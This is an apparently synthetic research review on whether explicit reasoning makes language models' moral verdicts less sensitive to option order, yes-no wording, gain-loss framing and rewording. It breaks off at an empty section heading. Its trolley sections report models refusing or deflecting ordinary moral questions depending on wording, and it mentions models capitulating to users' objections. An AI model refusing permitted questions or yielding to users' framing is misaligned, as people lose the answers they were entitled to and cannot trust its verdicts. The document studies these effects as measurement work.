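# Does explicit reasoning make AI moral verdicts less sensitive to framing, wording and option order?

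## What counts as an irrelevant change, and how stability is measured

People ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice on matters ranging from a quarrel with a partner to a medical choice. Companies use them to screen content and grade the output of other models. Their answers often depend on how a question is presented. A model may permit an act when the prompt lists "permissible" first and forbid it when "permissible" comes second. Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make their answers depend less on wording. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

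In this report, a moral verdict is a model's final answer to a moral question, such as "permissible" or "impermissible", and does not include the reasons the model gives. A presentation effect is a change in the verdict caused by a morally irrelevant change to the prompt.

### One dilemma, several wordings

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give models a dilemma in which a criminal gang holds hostages at an unknown location and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model chooses between "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader". An experimenter can pose the same choice in many ways.

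| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Refusing comes first | Killing comes first |
| Direction of the question | "Do you approve of killing the leader?" | "Do you oppose killing the leader?" |
| Gain or loss wording | "If you kill him, the hostages will be saved." | "If you do not kill him, the hostages will be lost." |
| Grammatical voice | "You kill the leader." | "The leader is killed by you." |
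| Language | English | Spanish |

The order in which two options are listed is morally irrelevant, so it gives no reason to judge them differently. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for order effects in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Each model compared pairs of moral violations, and the researchers tried to rank seven moral principles from its choices. In 26 of 30 sets, swapping the order within each pair changed the ranking or the places where no consistent ranking existed. This is a demanding test, because each ranking rests on 21 comparisons and a single reversal is enough to alter it.

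When a question is reworded from "approve" to "oppose", the answer word has to change for the verdict to stay the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, says that a yes to "do you approve?" should mirror a no to "do you oppose?". This treats the two verbs as opposites, which is reasonable for someone with a settled view, but someone with no view might honestly answer no to both.

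Huang calls two versions a flip pair if they pose the same decision and differ in a single presentation factor. Suppose a model endorses killing the leader 80% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer and 40% of the time when "no" is. The average, 60%, estimates the model's stance, its underlying leaning on the dilemma. If the experimenter has balanced the order of the answers, the 40-point gap is word pull, a tendency to favour a particular answer word whatever it means. Otherwise, position pull, a tendency to favour the option in a particular place, could produce the same gap. Huang also isolates verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict that remains after words, labels and order are balanced. People also show a yes-no bias, though a much weaker one.

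Gain-loss framing describes the same outcome as either a gain or a loss. *CogBias* (2026) cites the best-known case, in which "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same result for 600 people. *Framing Matters* (2026) defines framing effects as differences in presentation that alter judgment without changing the underlying facts. Putting a description of a killing in the passive voice also keeps the facts the same, because the killer and the victim don't change.

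Translation is a less clear case of an irrelevant change. A bilingual person's verdict on whether to kill the leader should not change when they read the case in Spanish, provided the translation is faithful, but moral vocabulary rarely matches word for word. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral values stressed in a scenario's wording predicted models' judgments differently across languages.

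### Changes that may carry moral information

In one version, Sauter and Schirmer replaced the group of hostages with "your family". In others, they added a clause about the further crimes that the killing could prevent, or described the hostages' terrified screams. Nearly all of their 22 models moved towards breaking the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people in their survey moved in the same direction. Many moral views hold that people owe more to their families than to strangers, and others deny it. A model that changes its verdict when the hostages are family may therefore be responding to a reason, and a study that treated the change as only one of wording would be taking a side in that dispute. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how far such sensitivity is desirable.

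Some changes are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One set of rewrites put the story in the third person, so that "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a sentence about "the main person" and a partner. This flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites from across the whole study and judged that every one kept the core conflict.

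A verdict that flips between the first-person and third-person versions may be defensible. The same people do the same things in both, but a sensible reader may discount a first-person post as one party's own account, while a third-person story reads like a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that such rewrites can change implied agency or social distance, and that these can matter morally. The 27.3% is therefore best read as a mixture of inconsistency and defensible responses, in unknown proportions.

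### Explicit reasoning and chance

Explicit reasoning is text that a model generates before its verdict. A user can prompt the model to reason step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. A developer can also train a model to produce long reasoning before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. A model trained this way is called a reasoning-trained model. Many providers add a thinking mode, a setting that turns reasoning on, off, up or down without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses this setting to test whether reasoning changes moral judgments within a single model. Comparing two different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because they may also differ in size, data and many other ways.

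A model asked to reason may not do so. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low-effort setting, wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. A null result from such a setting is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt because its output is sampled. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. The temperature setting controls how much the picks vary. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it picks a token with a 30% probability about 30% of the time. Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the probabilities of the first answer token directly, but that token comes before any reasoning, so they had to run all five models with reasoning off. When a model does reason, each step of the reasoning is also sampled, so two runs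 can diverge early. Self-consistency voting samples several reasoned answers to one prompt and takes the most common verdict.

### Flip rates and the noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two versions of a question. The noise floor is the flip rate between repeated runs of an identical prompt. Without the noise floor, a flip rate is hard to interpret.

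If a model answers "yes" with probability p to one version and q to the other, single answers to the two versions disagree with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p), which is the flip rate. Two answers to the first version disagree with probability 2p(1−p), and two answers to the second disagree with probability 2q(1−q). The average of these two floors is p(1−p) + q(1−q). Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p−q)².

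The square matters a good deal, because it makes moderate shifts nearly invisible.

| "Yes" to each version | Flip rate | Average noise floor | Excess | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 34% | 30% | 4 points | Stays yes |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 48% | 4 points | Changes |
| 95% and 5% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81 points | Changes |

A rewording that lowers a model's "yes" answers from 90% to 70% triples the share of "no" answers but adds only 4 percentage points to the flip rate. Some studies count a flip only when the most common verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer do this, using 60 samples for each scenario. Under this definition, the drop from 90% to 70% doesn't count as a flip, although an equal drop from 60% to 40% does. They therefore also report the average shift in probability and the share of scenarios on which a model starts close to 50%.

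Floors vary between models and persist at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), four models graded each chatbot answer ten times at that setting. The flip rate per item ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The way a study computes its floor can also make verdicts look more stable than they are. van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that small surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, against floors of roughly 4% to 13% depending on the model. Their floor counts a dilemma as unstable if any of three repeat runs differs. If a model gives one of two possible verdicts with probability p, that happens with probability 3p(1−p), which is 1.5 times the probability that two runs differ. The edits look harmless on average, but less so for GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, where they flipped 7.3% of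 verdicts against a floor of 3.9%, even with this generous way of counting.

Besides repeating the prompt, experimenters can use a paraphrase as a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of answers flipped. Paraphrasing the questions flipped 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Any edit to the factor of interest also changes the text, so to attribute an effect to that factor, an experimenter has to show that the effect is larger than that of an arbitrary rewording.

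Studies should report choice rates, meaning how often the model gives each verdict under each version, alongside flips. A flip count can miss a framing effect. In one task in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the decision model Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers, whatever the wording, yet loss wording lowered the probability it assigned to the risky option by 10.67 points on average. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), two models' choice rates still differed by 28 to 66 points between gain and loss wording, even when the models had extra information to read. By the formula above, gaps of that size would raise the flip rate at least 8 to 44 points above the noise floor.

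Choice rates can also miss changes in individual verdicts. If a rewording pushes half the dilemmas towards yes and half towards no, the average can stay the same. A flip can also be less than a full reversal. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), gain-loss framing changed the recommendation in 32.41% of cases, but 98.1% of those changes were to or from "uncertain".

### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

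Reasoning lets a model restate a case before judging it. If the prompt says "400 die", the model can work out that 200 live, then judge the case in a form that doesn't depend on which number the prompt gave. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* offers indirect support for this, since putting the gain and loss versions into a common form cut changed recommendations from 34.20% to 6.68%. Reasoning would bring the same benefit only if the model restates the case in this way.

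Explicit reasoning also delays the verdict. A model that must answer at once gives its verdict in its first token, where a tendency to write "yes" or name the first option has the most influence. If the model first writes several paragraphs about the hostages, its verdict also depends on that text.

However, the reasoning starts from the same slanted prompt. If the question is framed in terms of saving, the first sentence of the argument may be too, and each later sentence builds on the ones before. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe a man who questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which had made her anxious before. When they replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, and Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic". The models in that test gave their verdicts before explaining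 them, so the test cannot show what effect reasoning first would have had. It does show how readily a model produces reasons for whichever verdict the wording favours. In the same study, four models with extended reasoning still flipped 19.4% of verdicts when only the format of the instructions changed.

Reasoning may also make a model more decisive without making it less sensitive to wording. If a model gives a verdict 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under another, and reasoning raises both to 100%, the flips disappear, though wording may still affect closer cases just as much. If reasoning instead turns 60% and 40% into 100% and 0%, the flip rate rises from 52% to 100%. Huang therefore warns that a small bias can reflect either real robustness or saturation, where the model is so sure of its verdicts on the chosen dilemmas that nothing could change them.

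### Stability is not correctness

A model that answers "permissible" to every version of every dilemma is perfectly stable, with a flip rate and noise floor of zero, but it would approve of killing the hostages as readily as killing their captor. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of models as graders, states that its flip rate measures the stability of decisions, not their correctness. A changed verdict can also be an improvement. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how models react when a user objects, points out that a single flip rate counts both corrections and capitulations.

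Training can make a model's verdicts more stable when options are reordered without making them less sensitive to framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on its own moral arguments reduced how often it changed its verdict when the options were reversed, from 14.3% of cases to 6.6%. The rate at which it sided with whoever told the story barely moved, from 45.3% to 44.0%, and the rate at which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Wasson and colleagues note, in discussing their rankings, that weighing moral values requires consistent choices, but that a process with no moral content could also produce them.

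A good judge must also respond to morally relevant changes in the case. Sauter and Schirmer reran two models with reasoning on, and this changed most of the shifts caused by their moral variations by no more than 1.5 points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent shifted it towards breaking the rule by 17.5 points without reasoning and 11.6 points with reasoning. Whether the smaller shift is an improvement depends on how much weight the prevented harm deserved.

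## Early experiments on chat models and step-by-step prompts

The clearest early evidence that chatbots' moral verdicts depend on wording comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared how several language models and a representative US sample of 285 people responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). All four are chat models several generations old and lack the reasoning training that is now common.

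In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the common good, for example over whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these. In the other thirteen, the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, for example over whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Here the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for inaction over action. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a rule, so a general respect for rules cannot explain this bias.

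In a preregistered second study with 474 people (490 in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*), Cheung and colleagues posed logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. They found the omission bias again. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice.

### Telling the two biases apart

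In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. In a variant, the call has not started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so you can help without changing what you are doing. Asking two opposite questions about each situation separates the biases.

| Situation | Question | Answer if you want to help | Answer if you favour inaction | Answer if you favour "no" |
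|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" to the first question could come from either bias. Only the pattern across questions tells them apart.

Both biases were larger in the models than in people. 404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. In a third study, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people and four models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8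 and 33.7 points for the models.

The preprint reports that GPT-4o was the one model without the yes-no bias, while the published abstract says only that "most" models had it. GPT-4o may be an exception only on the second study's dilemmas, because the range of 9.8 to 33.7 points covers all four models, including GPT-4o.

The yes-no bias is a presentation effect, since no moral view favours the word "no" itself. Omission bias is harder to classify because many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that leans towards inaction may partly reflect that view. This explanation is less convincing for the questions about helping, where the models were far more altruistic when altruism required no action.

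A clear yes-no bias could come from a tendency to choose a particular word, to choose the option in a particular position, or not to endorse whatever the question proposes. Huang later varied these factors separately, using dilemmas partly drawn from Cheung and colleagues.

### Training for chat as the likely source

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the origin of the biases. According to Dolan, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The second had further training (fine-tuning) for use as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not.

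Centaur is a useful control because it suggests that not all fine-tuning produces these biases. But the comparison covers only one model family, and fine-tuning for chat combines several kinds of examples and feedback, any of which could be responsible. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees a sensible answer to one wording cannot know that the model would give the opposite advice under another.

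Cheung and colleagues varied the role given to the model, asking it either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would, but they did not test whether reasoning before answering would help. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, note that the study did not test any way of reducing the biases. The early evidence on step-by-step prompts comes from experiments on the order and labelling of options.

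### Averaging over question forms

Researchers can reduce the influence of wording on their measurements without changing the model. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this by asking each question in six forms. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly preferable, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, in which neither is. They used three templates, which asked the model to choose a letter, repeat its preferred option or compare the two actions, and presented each template in both option orders. They sampled answers to every form, calculated how often the model chose each action, and averaged the six results with equal weight.

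An average alone can mislead. Suppose one model always agrees to assist in a suicide under three of the forms and never under the other three, while another agrees half the time under every form. Both average 50%, but the first is decided and sensitive to wording, while the second is undecided. Scherrer and colleagues therefore added two measures. One is the average entropy within each form, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when it is evenly split. The other is consistency across forms:

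consistency = 1 − the average over forms z of KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here p_z is the model's distribution of choices under form z, p̄ is the average distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, entropy and consistency are both 0 for the first model and both 1 for the second.

Most of the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues tested chose the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios. Some were uncertain even there, some of them because they were sensitive to the question's wording. Averaging answers across question forms helps a researcher estimate such a model's stance, but it doesn't help a user who asks once. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also depends on which forms the researcher includes and how much weight each receives.

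Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that without such balancing, a model's moral decisions can depend on how the answer options are labelled. They repeated an earlier experiment by Takemoto, in which a model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2" to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. With 50,000 scenarios and the small model Llama 2 7B, they reproduced Takemoto's results almost exactly. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite preference.

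The original scenarios also distributed characteristics unevenly between the labels. If the option that spares the young appears more often as "Case 1", a model biased towards "Case 1" will seem to favour sparing the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, several apparent preferences disappeared and some models seemed to choose at random. The models did well across prompt variations when a scenario posed no real dilemma, which suggests that labels matter most when a model has no strong preference. Takemoto's prompt required a one-word answer, so the models showed this instability without explicit reasoning.

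### Swapping options and labels

In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) used MoralChoice to study option order and labels together. They compared each model's answer to an original question with its answers after three kinds of swap. Their consistency score is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the same action before and after a swap. The table shows how two models with no moral preference would respond to a question about assisting in a suicide.

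| Version | First line | Second line | Model that always picks the first line | Model that always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Refuse | B. Assist | Refuses | Refuses |
| Swap the texts | A. Assist | B. Refuse | Assists | Assists |
| Swap the labels | B. Refuse | A. Assist | Refuses | Assists |
| Swap whole lines | B. Assist | A. Refuse | Assists | Refuses |

If a model always picks the first line, its answers stay perfectly consistent when only the labels are swapped. Swapping whole lines likewise fails to expose a model that always picks the same label. Llama-2-13b, which tended to choose B, was nearly such a model. In high-ambiguity scenarios its consistency was 10.7% when the labels were swapped and 90.0% when whole lines were, so a study using only one of these swaps would have found it either very unstable or very stable.

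Across twelve models, consistency averaged 84.8% in low-ambiguity scenarios and 60.7% in high-ambiguity ones. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among the ten open models, average confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in consistency.

### Step-by-step prompts on GPT-3.5

Zhou and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They compared it with a plain prompt, which asked for an immediate answer, and a few-shot prompt, which put example questions and answers before the real question. The table gives average consistency in per cent, with the standard deviation across the three swaps in brackets. Without labels, only one swap is possible, so there is no standard deviation.

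| Labels | Ambiguity | Plain | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | High | 53.9 (14.1) | 78.9 (5.4) | 59.4 (5.5) |
| A and B | Low | 78.3 (22.7) | 97.7 (1.7) | 83.8 (2.7) |
| C and D | High | 68.8 (0.4) | 74.3 (2.2) | 71.0 (5.1) |
| C and D | Low | 43.0 (3.2) | 97.0 (2.0) | 87.3 (0.9) |
| None | High | 71.6 | 86.5 | 70.7 |
| None | Low | 96.9 | 99.4 | 91.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both techniques substantially improve average consistency and reduce the spread, which is true of chain-of-thought prompting with the labels A and B but not of all their results. With the labels C and D, chain-of-thought prompting widened the spread in high-ambiguity scenarios from 0.4 to 5.1. Without labels, it lowered consistency by 0.9 points in high-ambiguity scenarios and by 5.6 points in low-ambiguity ones, where the right answer should be obvious.

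Step-by-step reasoning thus seems to have helped GPT-3.5 mainly with the labels. Few-shot prompting did better in every row without asking for any reasoning, so much of the instability probably came from how the model handled the answer format. A few solved examples corrected most of that in the low-ambiguity scenarios.

The losses without labels are hard to interpret. The chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to reason in steps, but the question still said "Respond solely by repeating one of the following options exactly". This contradiction may have hurt some answers. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero but do not report how much the results vary between identical runs, so chance could also account for some of the drop.

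The reasoning was also brief by current standards. In Zhou and colleagues' printed example, the model takes six one-line steps, such as weighing the consequences of breaking the promise, to decide whether to reveal a friend's dangerous secret. A step-by-step prompt relies on the model's existing habits, whereas reasoning training changes the model itself, so a reasoning-trained model could respond quite differently to a reworded dilemma.

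### Step-by-step prompts and inaction

Lee and colleagues ran the test that earlier work on omission bias lacked, again using prompts rather than reasoning training. They rewrote high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios in pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's permission, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias. One "yes" and one "no" show a consistent preference about whether the deer should be killed.

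Across eight models, the omission bias rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. These rates come from 218 unusually contested pairs, which Lee and colleagues selected because a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on those pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample of all valid pairs.

They then compared the immediate answer with four other prompts:

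- Reason step by step, then answer.
- State a general moral principle, then apply it.
- Give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again.
- Give a tentative answer, imagine the case with the default reversed, then answer again.

On average, the first two prompts lowered omission bias and made the models more consistent across each pair. The two that began with a tentative answer increased omission bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose inaction when it must answer early, then uses its reasoning to justify that answer. This fits the results, but the last two prompts also differ from the first two by including an instruction to consider an opposite or reversed case. A cleaner test would keep the reasoning instruction the same and change only when the model answers.

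Step-by-step reasoning and the principle prompt also raised action bias, so omission bias may have fallen partly because models switched from two "no" answers to two "yes" answers, which would make them no more consistent than before.

Another weakness of the design is that "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that favors the word "no" scores the same as one that prefers inaction, and Cheung and colleagues had found both tendencies in chat models. Reasoning may therefore have weakened either tendency or both. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would help to separate them.

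## Reasoning and non-reasoning models on reworded trolley problems

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) looks for an effect of reasoning training by putting the same dilemma to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers directly, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason.

They used two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who favour whatever does the most good, would sacrifice the one person in both cases. Deontologists, who hold that people have rights that the greater good cannot override, object most strongly to pushing the man.

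In 1,000 requests, GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the man, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues asked whether logically stronger models might be more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic, and remarked that o1-mini apparently used its extra processing to produce more stable answers. They acknowledge that they tried only one wording of each dilemma, so stability here means agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. There was already good reason to vary the wording, because Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, had found that the first ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how they put the question.

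### Four models and four wordings

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 and then reworded the prompts. It tested two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two with it, o3-mini and o3. The study used o3-mini because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. The replication used 1,000 requests for each model and dilemma. The test of wordings used 100 for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

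The four main prompts were:

- **Original:** the prompt names the dilemma without describing it, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and demands "Yes or No" and the number of deaths.
- **Reversed:** the same, with "No or Yes".
- **Described:** the prompt sets out the whole scenario before asking "Should I pull the lever?"
- **Neutral:** the prompt names the dilemma and asks "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

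The table gives the percentage of yes answers to the trolley problem. Brackets show the percentage of responses that were neither yes nor no, where this was more than 5%.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
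| o3 | Yes | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |

With the described and neutral prompts, all four models nearly always pulled the lever, so reasoning did not make them more utilitarian in this case. Even with the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered yes as often as o3-mini. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim likewise found GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training, "outright utilitarian" on similar dilemmas.

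Himmelreich treats the rewordings as equivalent in meaning, which is doubtful for the neutral prompt. Someone who thinks pulling the lever is allowed but optional could consistently answer no to "Should I?" and yes to "Is it morally permissible?", so GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% between those prompts may partly reflect the change in question. Its rise to 100% when the prompt described the scenario is better evidence of a presentation effect, because the question stayed the same. However, the supplement prints the described prompt without the request for a death count. If Himmelreich sent it in that form, the missing request may also have affected the answers.

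### What refusals do to the trolley results

GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of responses and no in only 17%. It refused to answer in 21% and discussed the dilemma without deciding in 48%. Himmelreich concludes that asking "Should I?" triggers safety refusals, and that these refusals, rather than any deontological commitment, explain the low yes rate.

Refusals account for most of the gap, but not all of it. Even if every undecided response were counted as a yes, GPT-4o would have reached only 83% with the original prompt, against 100% when the prompt described the scenario. Another wording in the supplement provides stronger evidence. Asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o never refused outright, but it answered yes only 38% of the time and no 59% of the time. Its verdict on the lever therefore appears less settled than the figures of 99% and 100% suggest.

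The refusal rate also depends on how researchers classify responses. Many of GPT-4o's responses began with an apology and then discussed the ethics at length. Himmelreich followed Pfeffer and colleagues in counting these as undecided, which put refusals at 13.7% in the 1,000-request trolley run. Counting them as refusals instead raised the rate to 43.6% and left the yes and no rates unchanged.

Safety training may explain why refusals depend on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained earlier models to comply or refuse based on the intent a prompt suggests. In the paper's example, o3 answered one request for technical information but refused another for the same information because the second sounded more malicious. Without context, a question about pushing someone off a bridge can sound like a threat or a cry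 for help. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, Himmelreich found 28 responses in which o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis and recommended mental health services.

Newer models can show a similar sensitivity. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses more often after any kind of moral priming, meaning instructions that push it towards one ethical outlook. OpenAI moved away from flat refusals starting with GPT-5, so the refusal rates for o3 and o3-mini may not apply to its current models.

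### The pattern reverses on the footbridge

On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o's answers were steady across wordings, but those of the two reasoning-trained models changed. Each cell gives the percentages of yes, no and refusal, in that order.

| Model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
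| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

Listing "No" before "Yes" hardly changed how often o3-mini and o3 answered yes, but it made both models refuse less often and answer no more often. Refusals by o3-mini fell by 34 percentage points and its no answers rose by 34. For o3, refusals fell by 27 points and no answers rose by 26. A study that reported only yes rates would have found almost no effect of option order.

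Leaving out refusals creates a different problem, because the yes rate can then change even when the number of yes answers doesn't. Pfeffer and colleagues left them out of their headline comparison, which raised o1-mini's yes rate on the footbridge problem from 40% to 60%. If refusals are also left out of Himmelreich's figures, o3-mini's yes rate falls from 14% to 4% when the options are swapped, although it answered yes twice in both conditions. The 14% is based on only 14 answers.

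Describing the scenario also ended o3-mini's refusals, but this time yes answers rose by 69 points and no answers by only 17. The description probably changed the model's verdict as well as whether it gave one, because if each refusal had hidden a fixed verdict, the two changes in wording should have produced similar mixtures of yes and no. The description states that the man's body will stop the trolley and save five people, which the original prompt does not.

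Refusals also don't explain the differences that remain among clear answers. With refusals excluded, o3 answered yes 61% of the time with the described prompt and 9% with the neutral one. The results on this dilemma support a weaker form of Pfeffer and colleagues' claim, since the reasoning-trained models answered yes more often than GPT-4o with every prompt. However, GPT-4o-mini had the highest yes rate in the table, at 92% with the neutral prompt.

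### Robust on one case, variable on the other?

Himmelreich concludes that reasoning led to robust answers on the trolley problem but variable ones on the footbridge. One test of this is the gap between each model's highest and lowest yes rates across the four prompts, which the next table lists in percentage points.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 86 | 0 |
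| GPT-4o-mini | No | 12 | 92 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0 | 69 |
| o3 | Yes | 11 | 38 |

GPT-4o's results fit Himmelreich's conclusion on both dilemmas, but GPT-4o-mini's don't fit it on either. GPT-4o-mini varied about as little as o3 on the trolley problem and more than either reasoning-trained model on the footbridge. With only two models of each kind, the contrast Himmelreich draws depends heavily on GPT-4o.

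A further prompt shows that GPT-4o-mini's steadiness on the trolley problem was misleading. Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offered the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". A model that favours pulling should answer no. GPT-4o-mini had chosen to pull the lever in all 100 responses to the original prompt, but it answered yes to this one 91% of the time. In Huang's terms, its stance averages about 55% in favour of pulling, with a gap of 91 points between the two forms of the question.

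A pull towards the word "yes" is the obvious explanation, but an incomplete one, because GPT-4o-mini answered no to pushing the man at least 93% of the time with three of the four footbridge prompts. It may also have had trouble with the negation. A pull towards the first option could have contributed too, since "yes" came first in both forms of the question, but reversing the order in the original prompt changed only 12% of its answers.

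The reasoning-trained models adjusted their answers when the rewording swapped the meanings of yes and no. o3-mini went from 100% yes to 100% no, so it chose to pull the lever every time. o3 answered no 89% of the time and never answered yes, and nearly all its other responses were refusals. This is the best evidence in the study that reasoning-trained models respond to the meaning of a question rather than favoring the word yes or no, but it comes from a single dilemma on which each model already gave nearly the same answer every time.

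The reasoning model o3 refused between 2% and 12% of the time across the seven trolley prompts in the supplement, so Himmelreich's remark that no wording of the trolley problem triggered refusals in the reasoning models is not quite right. The wording affected how often o3 refused but hardly changed its answers. In the six prompts where yes meant pulling the lever, it answered yes 565 times and no once.

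### The same model name, nine days apart

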